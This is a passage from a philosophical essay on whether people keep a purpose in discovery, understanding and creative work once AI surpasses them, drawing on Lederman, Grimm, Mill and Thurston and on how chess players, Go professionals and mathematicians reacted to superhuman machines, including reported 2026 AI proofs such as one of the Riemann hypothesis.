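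His example is the British explorer Robert Falcon Scott, who reached the South Pole in January 1912. Scott's motorised sledges had failed, and his party had hauled their loads the rest of the way themselves. The Norwegian Roald Amundsen had got there a month earlier with skis and dogs. When Scott saw Amundsen's flag he was devastated to have reached this "awful place" without "the reward of priority", and he died on the way back.

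Lederman then rejects the premise that discovery is valuable in its own right. Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin saved thousands of lives, perhaps millions. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before him, we would not think Fleming's life had gone any worse, because he relieved a great deal of human suffering and the alien did not. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters because of what it brings about, which may be the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself, or the solution to a practical problem.

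Scott's misery is only an apparent counterexample, because he was in a race, and coming second defeats the purpose of a race. As Lederman remarked to a reader of his essay, Amundsen had little interest in the science and treated the journey as a sport. If Scott had wanted only to measure the ice, he would have lost very little by arriving second. Scientists race too, and they have a good reason to reward the winner, because the first person to publish a cure gives others something they lacked and the second usually does not. Priority is then a sign of having contributed something, and in the Fleming case, where one is present without the other, we care about the contribution.

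Being first may still be worth something. When another reader suggested that most mountaineers don't mind if someone has climbed the mountain before them, Lederman replied that an Everest climber had told him that opinions varied but mountaineers generally agreed that it was very special to do something first. Yet nearly everyone who climbs Everest knows that others have already done it, so being first can hardly be most of what makes the climb worthwhile.

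### Varying the Fleming case

The Fleming case is persuasive partly because the alien changes so little about Fleming's situation. Fleming never hears of the alien, he could not have got penicillin by asking for it, and his patients need him. With a superintelligence, people would know the machine had the answer, they could get it within seconds, and no patient would be waiting for a human to find it. Any of these differences might matter, so it helps to vary them one at a time.

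Suppose first that Fleming learns about the alien at the end of his life. He might be as disappointed as Scott, but his work would still have saved his patients. Knowing about the alien beforehand does not seem much worse. Many great scientists believed in a God who already knew everything they were trying to find out, and this does not seem to have discouraged them. That God did not tell them the answers. One of Lederman's readers similarly imagined an AI that knows the value of BB(7) but refuses to tell anyone until a human has worked it out. BB(7) is an enormous number that measures how long a certain kind of very simple program can run before it stops. Mathematicians who wanted the number would still have to do the work, so their position would be much like Fleming's.

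Now suppose that the aliens land the day before Fleming publishes and give everyone penicillin, so that his discovery helps nobody. In this case his life does seem to have gone less well than it might have, but that is because he did not save all those people, and he would not have saved them even if he had beaten the aliens to the discovery by a week. This supports Lederman's view that priority is not what matters. It also means that inquiry would lose some of its value under a superintelligence, because it would no longer solve practical problems, which is one of the three things that Lederman says make discovery matter. He counts meeting other people's needs as a separate good, and thinks losing it would be more serious than losing discovery.

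The last change is to make the answer available on request. If Fleming could get penicillin by asking, it would be terrible of him to spend ten years looking for it while patients died, because nobody is entitled to the pleasure of finding a result slowly when lives depend on it. The choice is more interesting for a mathematician who has a finished proof to hand and no lives at stake. Another of Lederman's readers recalled training for school mathematics competitions, and said that neither the existence of solutions nor the presence of much better competitors dulled the joy of it. That is good evidence that people can love working on solved problems. But a competition problem takes hours at most, and the rules forbid looking up the answer. Three years of work is a lot to ask of someone who could read the proof at any moment. Once the machine can supply the answer, wanting it is no longer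 a reason to do the work, so the mathematician has to want the work itself or the understanding that comes from doing it.

In all these versions, Fleming finds penicillin himself. If he had instead found the complete recipe in a dead colleague's notebook and passed it on, he would have saved just as many people, and we would be grateful to him, but we would admire him less as a scientist. So Lederman's conclusion seems too strong, because the discoverer's own part in a discovery has some value apart from the discovery's effects.

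The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives a similar example. A surgeon whose memory is failing picks the right blood vessel for a heart bypass by luck. The patient does as well as they would have with a healthy surgeon, but we value the operation differently from one that succeeded through skill. Skilful success is an achievement, a worthwhile result that someone brings about by their own competent effort. The result doesn't have to be new, so the girl with her proof of Pythagoras's theorem has achieved something. Competence alone doesn't determine how much an achievement is worth. Rediscovering a theorem that anyone can look up is worth more than competently counting the blades of grass on a lawn, but less than discovering the theorem for the first time.

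### Why understanding is hard to hand over

Having the answer is sometimes not enough, even for the person who asked the question. In *Understanding and veritism*, Pritchard (2024) imagines someone who gets the correct answer from an expert and knows it is correct, but can't make sense of it. Pritchard thinks this person should keep inquiring, because caring about the truth involves wanting to understand it.

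Some philosophers hold that nobody can pass on understanding by testimony (telling someone that something is so). Grimm (2019) sets out their reasons in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How* before disagreeing with them. Myles Burnyeat, a scholar of ancient philosophy, argued that understanding consists in seeing how things are connected. A pupil can believe a teacher who says that certain statements prove a theorem, but still has to see the connection. Alison Hills treats understanding as an ability to draw conclusions about new cases. Someone who understands that a window broke because a heavy brick hit it can work out that a raindrop would not have broken it. People do not usually acquire abilities, such as riding a bicycle, just by listening to an explanation.

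Grimm replies that these philosophers have considered only difficult examples. While waiting for a train at Paddington Station, he heard an announcement that a passenger's illness had delayed it. He understood immediately why it was late, because he already knew how illness on a train might hold it up. Listeners pick up understanding easily when they are prepared and may not pick it up at all when they aren't, which is why physicists don't try to explain quantum mechanics to nine-year-olds. Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, adds that explaining is more than telling, because it uses comparisons and the listener can ask questions. Alfred Hitchcock, for example, is supposed to have explained suspense by contrasting a bomb under a table that goes off, which is only a surprise, with a bomb that doesn't. Hazlett also points out that nobody can believe something for another person either,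 so understanding is less special in this respect than Burnyeat made it seem.

These replies are convincing, but a person still has to follow even the best explanation, and how much work that takes depends on what they already know. A superintelligence could therefore understand everything without reducing how much people can come to understand, even if they could no longer be the first to understand it.

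But the work might become very slight if a machine could detect exactly what each pupil had already grasped and supply the one missing step. Whether that would be entirely good depends on why understanding is valuable. Grimm's earlier survey, *The value of understanding* (2012), examines three reasons philosophers have given for ranking understanding above knowledge: it is more transparent to the person who has it, it mirrors the world better, and it is a greater intellectual achievement.

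The claim about transparency, that people cannot understand something without knowing that they do, looks doubtful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people are sure they grasp how their zodiac sign shapes their lives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), the philosopher of science Henk de Regt argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The false sense of mastery that chatbots may encourage is an example of the feeling without the understanding.

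Pritchard has defended the view that understanding is always an achievement, because it takes either considerable ability or the overcoming of a serious obstacle. Hazlett's counterexample is someone who comes home to a shredded pillow and a dog chewing on a scrap of it, and who understands at once, with no effort, what happened. Another objection is that if understanding got all its value from difficulty, a perfect teacher would make it worthless, yet we don't usually think that good teachers deprive their pupils of something valuable.

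The philosopher Sasha Mudd, writing in Prospect, argues that hard-earned learning makes people better able to bear frustration and uncertainty, to weigh evidence and to work with people who disagree with them. If so, a teacher who removed every obstacle would do some harm. But students have always acquired these virtues by working on problems that others solved long ago, so Mudd's argument gives no reason to think the problems must be new.

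The idea that understanding mirrors the world offers the most to people living alongside a superintelligence. On this view, someone who understands a thing has something like a mental map of how its parts depend on one another. If having such a map is good in itself, it does not matter who drew the first one or how long the person took to learn it. Lederman accepts a modest version of this view. He thinks it is plausibly good in itself to understand mathematics or the nature of our existence, even if something else understood them first. He mentions a Buddhist text in which seeing that all things are impermanent turns a person away from suffering, and nobody has to be the first to see it. He finds little comfort in this, because he was trained to produce knowledge rather than acquire it. But he suspects that his values are out of date, and someone who had never expected to produce knowledge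 would not have his reason for grief.

### When nobody can follow the reasons

All of this assumes that people can follow the machine's explanations. The Riemann proof already strains that assumption, and mathematicians have lived with a milder version of the problem for fifty years in the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) tells its history. In 1879 Alfred Kempe supposed that some map needed a fifth colour and considered the smallest such map. It must contain a region with five or fewer neighbours. Kempe argued that one could always remove that region, colour the rest with four colours, and then swap colours until the region could be put back and given one of the four. This would mean that the map had needed only four colours.

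Eleven years later Percy Heawood found that the swapping could fail when the region had five neighbours. Mathematicians kept Kempe's strategy but needed a far longer list of arrangements, at least one of which must appear in any such map. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken got the list down to 1,482 and had computers check each one. A simpler computer proof in 1997 used 633 arrangements.

A person can understand why checking every arrangement on the list would prove the theorem, but nobody has an explanation of why they all pass that is short enough to hold in mind. So mathematicians kept working on the question even though they knew the answer. In March 2026 a team of six posted another computer proof, with 8,202 arrangements. It is in some ways more complicated than earlier proofs, but the team chose the arrangements so that a computer could deal with many at once. The earlier method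 took about n² steps to colour a map of n regions, and the new one takes about n log n. For a thousand regions, ignoring constant factors, that is roughly ten thousand steps instead of a million. One of the six, Carsten Thomassen, still wants a proof that doesn't use a computer, and says he will never stop thinking about it.

Thomassen's persistence shows that inquiry can continue after the answer is known. A superintelligence would change his situation, because it could presumably tell him whether a short proof exists and, if one does, show it to him. If none existed, he would at least learn that he had not missed one.

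In a more extreme case, a machine's reasons might use concepts no human could acquire. A nine-year-old can grow up and study physics, but no amount of study would help people understand these reasons. People might not even be able to learn the results. Grimm notes that someone who has never heard of phonemes or allophones gains no knowledge from being told that phonemes can take variant allophones. They can at most accept that the sentence is true, which Hazlett distinguishes from believing what it says. If the machine's results were like this, people could accept its word that they were true, and perhaps benefit from a medicine based on them, without knowing what the machine had discovered.

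The worry about discovery is in one way weakest for truths that no human could grasp, though it may seem worst there. No human would ever have discovered such truths, so the machine takes nothing from anyone by finding them. The truths people might have discovered are ones they can grasp, and a well-disposed machine could explain those. People would lose what Hofstadter and Lederman describe, the ability to follow the most important work of their time. That loss is real, but it would be the same even if every truth within human reach were left for humans to discover.

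People who get used to accepting conclusions they can't understand might also stop checking the ones they can. In chapter 3 of *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill warned that a person who adopts an opinion without finding its grounds convincing is likely to weaken their own reason. He was writing about customs, which people can examine if they take the trouble. His warning doesn't apply to conclusions people could never understand, but it would apply if they stopped examining the others too. In the experiments on film trivia, some participants gave up their own correct answers for a chatbot's wrong ones.

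### What a maker contributes

Machines could use up the discoveries open to people, but not the poems or pictures people might make. Painters who paint the same hill make different pictures, whereas a second proof of a theorem establishes the same fact as the first. The threat to makers is that machines will outdo them, and how serious that is depends on whether the value of making lies in the product, the process, or what the maker expresses.

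Mill imagined this threat long before computers existed. He supposed that "automatons in human form" could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try legal cases, and even put up churches and say prayers. He thought it would be a considerable loss to replace even the people of his own day with these automatons, though he considered those people poor specimens of what human nature could become. He believed that it matters not only what people do but also "what manner of men they are that do it".

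Mill's list mixes very different activities. Corn grown by a machine is as good to eat as any other. A prayer said by a machine on someone's behalf hardly seems to be a prayer, because the point was for that person to pray. Most things people make fall between the two, with a chair closer to the corn and a love letter closer to the prayer.

The passage is also easy to misuse. Mill objects to replacing people with automatons, and a friendly AI would not replace anyone. He would ask whether people kept developing under such an AI. He thought that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use, and that a person who lets the world choose their plan of life needs only an ape's talent for imitation. By that standard, a woman who lets machines grow her corn while she learns the cello loses nothing important, but she loses a good deal if she also lets them decide that she should learn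 the cello. Mill even asked whether human intellect would still be necessary if there were nothing new to be done. He thought it would, because people who do old things should still know why they do them, and not do them "like cattle". Part of his reason was that civilisation decays when everyone forgets the grounds of its beliefs. That part would no longer apply if a superintelligence remembered them for us, but his view that it is better to be someone who knows why would still hold.

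One of Lederman's readers argued that people watch high-jumpers to see a human being jump, but that with art they care about the final product and not how it was made. If that is right, an audience with access to better work by machines would have no reason to look at anything by a person. Lederman replied that people might come to value the human part of art more than they do now.

People already care to some extent about who made a thing. A collector who learns that a painting is a perfect forgery feels cheated, although the picture on the wall is the same. But people care much less about who made a great deal of what is produced for a living. Few of us know who designed our wallpaper or composed the music for a television series, and we would probably not notice if a machine took over. That would be a serious problem for anyone who wants strangers to choose their work on its merits, but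 not for someone who plays the piano for pleasure, which never depended on being better than a recording.

The value of art as expression is harder to judge. Another reader told Lederman that art is communication between people, so without a human creator it is "dead stuff". Lederman doubted this. He saw no reason why art by an intelligent, conscious AI should mean less, and he thought people might gain a lot from communicating with such an AI. He may well be right, but however much an AI had to say, its art would not express what other people had to say or replace hearing from someone close to us.

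The danger to expression comes from machines that help people say things. Lederman compares this to the decline of handwriting, which was once part of a person's style, and asks whether people will lose their voice when AI helps with everything they write. A man who has a machine improve all his letters may send better ones, but his friends may learn less about him from each.

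## What happened when machines surpassed people at chess, Go and mathematics

Chess players have lived with superior machines since the 1990s and Go players since 2016, while mathematicians are only now beginning to. Nobody has yet lived with a machine that is better at everything, so the experience of these three groups is the closest we have to direct evidence about the argument from purpose.

### Chess since 1997

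In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Chess programs, usually called engines, kept improving, and one running on a phone can now beat any human. People kept playing, so most of them must have reasons other than being the best or finding the best moves. The website Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. The pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* had a lot to do with that, so engines don't deserve the credit, but they clearly did not put people off.

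Chess lost some of its prestige. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, recall that people considered skill at chess a good measure of intelligence until engines beat the masters by mechanically searching through possible moves. People then largely abandoned that view, but they kept playing chess.

Top players complain about how much they have to memorise. They now prepare their openings with engines and learn long sequences of moves, which has made elite chess more technical. When Magnus Carlsen defended his world title against Fabiano Caruana in 2018, all twelve regular games were draws. Carlsen later gave up the title, saying he had no motivation to play another match for it. He has promoted a version of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are useless. Bobby Fischer proposed that version in 1996, a year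 before Kasparov's defeat, so the complaint is older than the engines' supremacy, although engines have made the problem much worse.

For some years after machines surpassed people at chess, people could still improve on the machines' play. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and programs, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were better at managing their engines. As engines improved, this advantage shrank, until a human partner was about as likely to spoil a good move as to correct a bad one. This is a reason to doubt that people and AI will remain partners in research indefinitely.

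### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the greatest Go players in history, by four games to one. Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told the *New York Times* that he had no longer been able to enjoy the game.

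Lee's explanation fits the most demanding version of the argument from purpose, in which effort counts only if it can make a person the best. But Lee had been the best, as very few Go players ever are. He also played professionally for more than three years after the match. By the time he retired, younger players had overtaken him and he had quarrelled with the Korean Go association over fees, so AI may not have been his only reason for leaving. Other professionals kept playing, including Shin Jin-seo, who soon became the world's leading player. Shin plays so much like the programs that Korean fans nicknamed him by combining his name with the words for artificial intelligence.

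Professional Go players also made significantly better moves after superhuman programs arrived. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move the program would have chosen. Once superhuman programs had arrived, players also made more moves that nobody had recorded before in the same position, and these novel moves were more likely to be good than earlier ones had been.

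The researchers suggest that the programs led players to abandon traditional strategies and explore. But some of the moves they count as novel may be imitation, since a player could have seen a program make a move that no human had played before 2016. In *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied about 750,000 professional moves from the years around AlphaGo and found the greatest improvement early in the game. Uncertainty is highest then and players have most to learn, but copying is also easiest, because players can memorise an opening at home. Younger players improved more than older ones.

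An experiment with AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, comes closer to testing whether people can understand what a superior machine has learned. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts inside the program's neural network, treating each as a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the positions along a line of play that AlphaZero selected with those along a line it rejected, and calculated what distinguished the two.

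They then discarded most of these candidates, keeping only concepts that were teachable and new. To check that a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of it and tested whether that version then played better in fresh ones. They also dropped concepts that patterns in human games already explained. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and tried a new set. All four did better on the new set, by between 6 and 42 percentage points.

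Each set had only about a dozen positions, so the smallest of these gains amounts to one more correct answer. There was also no comparison group to show how much the grandmasters would have improved through practice alone. Still, they learned something from a machine that had never studied a human game, which is an encouraging sign that a superintelligence's knowledge would not be wholly alien to people. But Schut and colleagues had selected what was teachable, so their result does not indicate how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

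Chess and Go were well placed to survive the arrival of better machine players. Tournaments ban engines because the public wants to see what people can do, and nobody needs the moves for anything else. Universities and funding agencies, however, pay mathematicians for results, and would find it hard to justify banning the best way of getting them.

### The results of 2026

In February 2026 the First Proof challenge gave AI developers a week to solve ten research-level problems that mathematicians chose because the answers were unlikely to be in the models' training data. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July Anthropic's Claude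 Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when a map defined by polynomials can be reversed by another such map. OpenAI's Astra then solved ten major open problems at once.

In August an unreleased version of Claude made progress towards proving the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some trivial ones, all lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%. Claude worked for a day and a half and coordinated about 60 subagents, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). Anthropic's staff had told it to "believe in yourself" after a first attempt failed.

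OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem followed in September. On October 6 the company released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. It withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error. On November 20 Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which a fluid that starts calm reaches infinite speed with nothing pushing it. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day.

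Hardly anyone had expected this. Klowden and Tao wrote in March that deep conjectures were still out of reach of a fully autonomous AI. Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis are among the seven Millennium Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Understanding AI reports that expert forecasters gave only a 10% chance that another of the seven would be solved by the end of the year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, guessed five weeks before the Riemann proof that one might come in 2050. All of these predictions underestimated AI, which is a reason to be wary of confident claims about which parts of mathematics will be left to people.

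### How mathematicians reacted

*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, an article in Understanding AI, draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians at the field's main international congress, held in Philadelphia in July. Many were optimistic, at least about the near future, which surprised the reporter.

Two winners of that year's Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics, disagreed about AI's future in the field. Jacob Tsimerman, who announced at the winners' press conference that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, was confident that AI would very soon be "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do. Yu Deng expected AI to help mathematicians rather than replace them. He thought people would supply new theories and ideas while AI filled in the technical details, and that people would redefine what counted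 as a detail as AI improved. He said the joy of studying mathematics would remain even as the way people study it changed.

Deng's prediction about the division of labour describes fairly well how mathematicians have coped with computers so far. Jordan Ellenberg wrote in 2014 that mathematicians had stayed just ahead of the machines "like action heroes outracing a fireball", and that once a laptop could do something they stopped calling it mathematics. They can keep doing this only while there is work left that computers can't do. Tsimerman pointed out that people had first said AI would never do mathematics, and then that it might win contests but would never do research.

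The Riemann proof already fits Deng's picture poorly. Alpöge chose the general approach, but Claude supplied key steps that he had not mastered. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many ideas that people had toyed with. The Riemann proof, he said, seemed to use "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to say whether the Riemann proof contained a new theory or mainly combined existing techniques.

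Deng could be right about the joy even if wrong about who will have the ideas. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis, used AI more heavily than anyone else the reporter met. He said he was now more motivated to read difficult textbooks, because AI had already pointed him to the results he needed. He also insisted on keeping the overall plan of each project in his own head, and wanted AI to develop his ideas without replacing them. His enthusiasm is good evidence about using AI as an assistant, but weaker evidence about how he would feel if AI produced better plans than his.

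The interviews also took place before the autumn, and some opinions were changing quickly. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto had been a prominent sceptic about AI in research mathematics. In February, after First Proof, he wrote that the technology was very likely "bigger than the computer". By the time of Astra's ten solutions, he had conceded a major bet about what AI could do. Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* quotes him as saying that models still could not do some kinds of high-quality research, but he expected this to change before long.

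The same article quotes Kirwin Hampshire, whose widely read post described "a profound spiritual crisis". Hampshire wrote in great distress that, for him, the feeling of learning mathematics was closely tied to discovery and creation. He asked whether authors would keep writing if Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, an imaginary library of every possible book, existed.

Lederman's argument that discovery is not valuable in its own right does little to ease this kind of distress. Hampshire was describing what made him love the subject, and an argument about value may not change that, even if Lederman is right about what makes a life go well. But Hampshire's question about the library has a fairly hopeful answer. Nearly every book in Borges's library is nonsense, so finding a good one would be at least as hard as writing it, and authors would still have plenty to do. A superintelligence would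 be more like a library with a perfect librarian, which is a bigger threat to authors who write to produce the book but no threat to those who write for enjoyment.

In *The Future of Mathematics* (2026), Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University found the tone of mathematicians' blog posts generally positive, although they all recognised that their working lives would change. Alpöge wrote in his announcement that the proof meant for him "a loss of a principal guiding light", but also that he thought it was the dawn of something far greater.

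Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, recalls fellow undergraduates who could understand new ideas but took much longer than the top students. Almost all of them gave up the dream of research and found something else to do. Sahai writes that every mathematician will now learn how it feels to be unable to keep up. His fellow students faced a milder form of the same problem. They could have kept learning at their own pace, but most chose not to make a career of it, which suggests that being far behind discourages people. But they also found other things to do, which will be harder if AI outdoes people in those fields too.

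All these people either chose to write about their feelings or spoke to a reporter, so they may not be typical. An anguished post probably spreads further than a contented one, and the medallists at a press conference have more reason than most to feel secure. They were also reacting within months of the events, in some cases within days, and their feelings might change. Lee Sedol retired three years after his match against AlphaGo, and a mathematician who was miserable in October might be enjoying a new problem by spring.

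### Losing the problems

Tao (2026) thinks mathematicians could run short of good open problems even though there are infinitely many possible problems. He compares this to a country surrounded by ocean but short of drinking water. Anyone can pose an unsolved problem, such as finding a digit of π extremely far along. Most such problems are worthless because they are too easy or too hard to teach anyone anything, or are unconnected to other questions.

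Mathematicians used to find good problems partly by noticing where their methods began to fail. Tao argues that in many areas AI has "flattened the difficulty landscape", so that they can no longer see which problems are promising. Some problems are still too hard for AI, but nobody can tell in advance which, and AI companies do not publish their failures. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a large AI effort to solve it first. Tao fears that mathematicians will respond by keeping their best ideas secret.

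This shortage is compatible with Monosov's and Murayama's models, in which a person who keeps learning has more and more questions. Tao expects a shortage of unsolved problems that would be instructive to solve, but a student still has as many things to wonder about as before. The shortage would therefore affect people who want to add to mathematics much more than those who want to learn it.

Tao also thinks that people gain more from working on a problem than from its solution. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* (2026) reports that in an October lecture at Caltech, he called open problems "lighthouses" that guide exploration rather than destinations. Failed attempts and partial progress can be worth more than the final answer. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, he holds that slow human proofs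 build mathematicians' expertise, help them map an area, suggest new directions and record instructive dead ends. A machine that goes straight to the result does not provide these benefits.

If a machine had proved the four-colour theorem in 1878, for example, Kempe might never have developed the strategy that remained useful after his own proof was found to be wrong. Alberto Romero (2026), who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, restates Tao's point as a choice between reading ten finished proofs and working out one in full. He says experts would not hesitate to work out the one, but this is a guess, and the answer probably depends on the proofs.

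Most of these benefits are to later mathematics. Expertise helps people solve further problems, and a record of dead ends helps the next person avoid them. This is a strong argument in 2026, since AI's abilities are uneven and people still have to decide what to do with its results. It would be much weaker if a superintelligence could solve the later problems too. Struggling with a problem might still make a person more patient, or help them see connections that a reader of the finished proof would miss. The experiments on persistence suggest that taking answers from a chatbot could weaken that patience, but they lasted minutes, while a research problem can occupy someone for decades.

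### Too many proofs

As mathematicians lose problems to AI, they are also gaining more proofs than they can read. Tao describes this as a move from proof scarcity to proof abundance. Solving a problem involves producing a proof, checking it and digesting it, by which he means absorbing it, simplifying it and placing it in context. When people did all three, each took roughly the same amount of time. AI has made producing proofs much faster than checking or digesting them. Computers have begun to speed up checking too, and by mid-October, 300 of the 719 main results left in OpenAI's October release were in a form that a computer could check.

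A mathematician with 45 years' experience writes in Nautilus (2026) that human mathematicians cannot understand most of OpenAI's manuscripts, because AI still writes mathematics badly. Sergiu Klainerman also complains that OpenAI released hundreds of results with little explanation of their main ideas and left mathematicians to find them. He reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin said the release had "annihilated" his field.

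Better AI could correct bad writing, and a friendly AI would have every reason to. Romero fears that an endless supply of theorems would leave people unable to tell which ones mattered, but a superintelligence could presumably advise on that too. He answers that a person must still decide what to build, teach or believe based on the results. This is a fair reason for people to keep learning mathematics, but it only requires some people to understand what the machine has found, which is a much smaller role than making the discoveries.

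### A proof that nobody had read

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the clearest example of having a proof without understanding it. When Alpöge announced the proof, he said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Several news outlets repeated the figure, but three days later he admitted the number was a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him as saying that he finds large numbers extremely funny and had not expected anyone to take this one literally.

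The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Independent mathematicians confirmed within a day that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge conceded in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". So for a short time no person understood the proof, including Alpöge, who had announced it.

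Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* (2026) explains why this was so strange. For most of history, convincing people that a theorem was true also meant explaining why it was true, since the only way to check a proof was to follow its reasoning. With Lean, people can confirm that a proof is correct without following it. Almost no mathematicians had doubted that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and Maynard said they had really wanted to know why. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI.

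Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that one did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, using Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. He argued that Alpöge had found the right book and taken it off the shelf, without pretending to have written it in the ordinary way. Calegari also wrote that "the work on RH can begin" now.

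The work began quickly. On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude's help, published two shorter versions of the code. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be easier to read, and the other has about 76,000. *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an article on the website Techno-Science, reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has been writing an account of the ideas for human readers, with help from three AI systems. A draft dated November 22 was 265 pages long and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results.

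The length of the original code was therefore a poor guide to how hard the proof is to understand. Alpöge said the code was "full of garbage" and expected most of the argument to prove unnecessary. If he is right, people might understand the proof within months, with AI's help. That is what one would hope for from a friendly AI, and it is slight evidence against the fear that its discoveries would be incomprehensible. But this is only one case, and Claude was working with concepts from human number theory, which a superintelligence might not use.

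### Understanding and credit

The usual reply to the claim that AI is bringing mathematics to an end is that mathematicians never wanted a list of answers. The best-known source of this reply is *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) by William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal for his work in geometry. Thurston observed that people new to computers might print out the first 10,000 prime numbers, then realize that they really wanted understanding rather than the printout. William Shanks may have been an exception, since he spent years on his table of reciprocals.

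In the 1970s Thurston proved several striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it, because Thurston was "cleaning it out". Romero compares AI to a Thurston who works in every field and never moves on.

But Thurston thought the subject still held many interesting questions, and he concluded that he had misjudged what his colleagues wanted. He had given them powerful theorems without teaching them the way of thinking behind them. "More than the knowledge, people want personal understanding," he wrote, adding that in a system driven by credit they also wanted and needed "theorem-credits". When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into sharing his ideas and left more of the theorems for others to prove, and this time people joined him.

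An AI could easily copy part of what Thurston did the second time, by explaining its ideas well. He also left theorems for others to prove, but if an AI did that, people who knew it could prove them itself at any moment might feel that they had earned little credit, and employers might agree.

Thurston's remark about credit also explains why it is hard to tell from the reactions of 2026 whether mathematicians are losing their purpose or their profession. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, says that proofs have always been a proxy for the real goal of human understanding, and that the proxy loses its value once machines can produce proofs without that understanding. Benjamin Collas of Kyoto University told Mint that published theorems were only the "residue" of shared understanding, and that AI had exposed the flaw in rewarding people for them. Yet mathematicians get jobs by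 publishing theorems. Sanderson suggests giving similar credit for new explanations that make a result feel natural, which might help as long as people write better explanations than AI does.

Avigad told Understanding AI that younger mathematicians, who have not yet secured permanent jobs, are generally the most anxious. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science said that OpenAI had solved "entire research programmes" and left young researchers little time to adapt. Tao, who has a Fields Medal and a permanent post, is also alarmed. In *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*, Bumiller found him doing very little mathematics, and one of his main concerns was that young people might lose years of work. Their distress would be reasonable even if all these mathematicians could find just as much purpose in studying what the machines had proved.

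If material needs were met, people would no longer fear for their jobs, but they would probably still want recognition. Calegari agrees with Tsimerman that mathematics is no longer the place to seek glory, but thinks people who want to understand it still have plenty to learn. Thurston's colleagues wanted both recognition and understanding, and many left their subject when there seemed likely to be no credit left to earn, even though there was still plenty in it to understand.

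## Whether purpose depends on being needed

A mathematician who runs out of problems can still teach, bring up children and drive a sick neighbour to hospital. Losing one way of contributing is easier to bear when people still depend on you in other ways. A superintelligence could take over those roles too, until nobody needed anybody else for any practical purpose. Lederman denies that discovery is valuable in its own right but thinks meeting other people's needs clearly is, so for him this would be the greater loss.

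### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become redundant. In shallow redundancy, the economy no longer needs paid human work. In deep redundancy, people also hardly need to put effort into anything else, including their own health, education and homes.

Shallow redundancy would put everyone in roughly the position of a person with a large private income. Smith notes in a Times of Israel blog that Bill Gates does not have to work but still has to brush his teeth and exercise. Bostrom thinks people could cope with this if their culture taught them to use leisure well, through hobbies, conversation, sport, the arts and spiritual life. He calls the problem "relatively superficial", and most of *Deep Utopia* is about deep redundancy.

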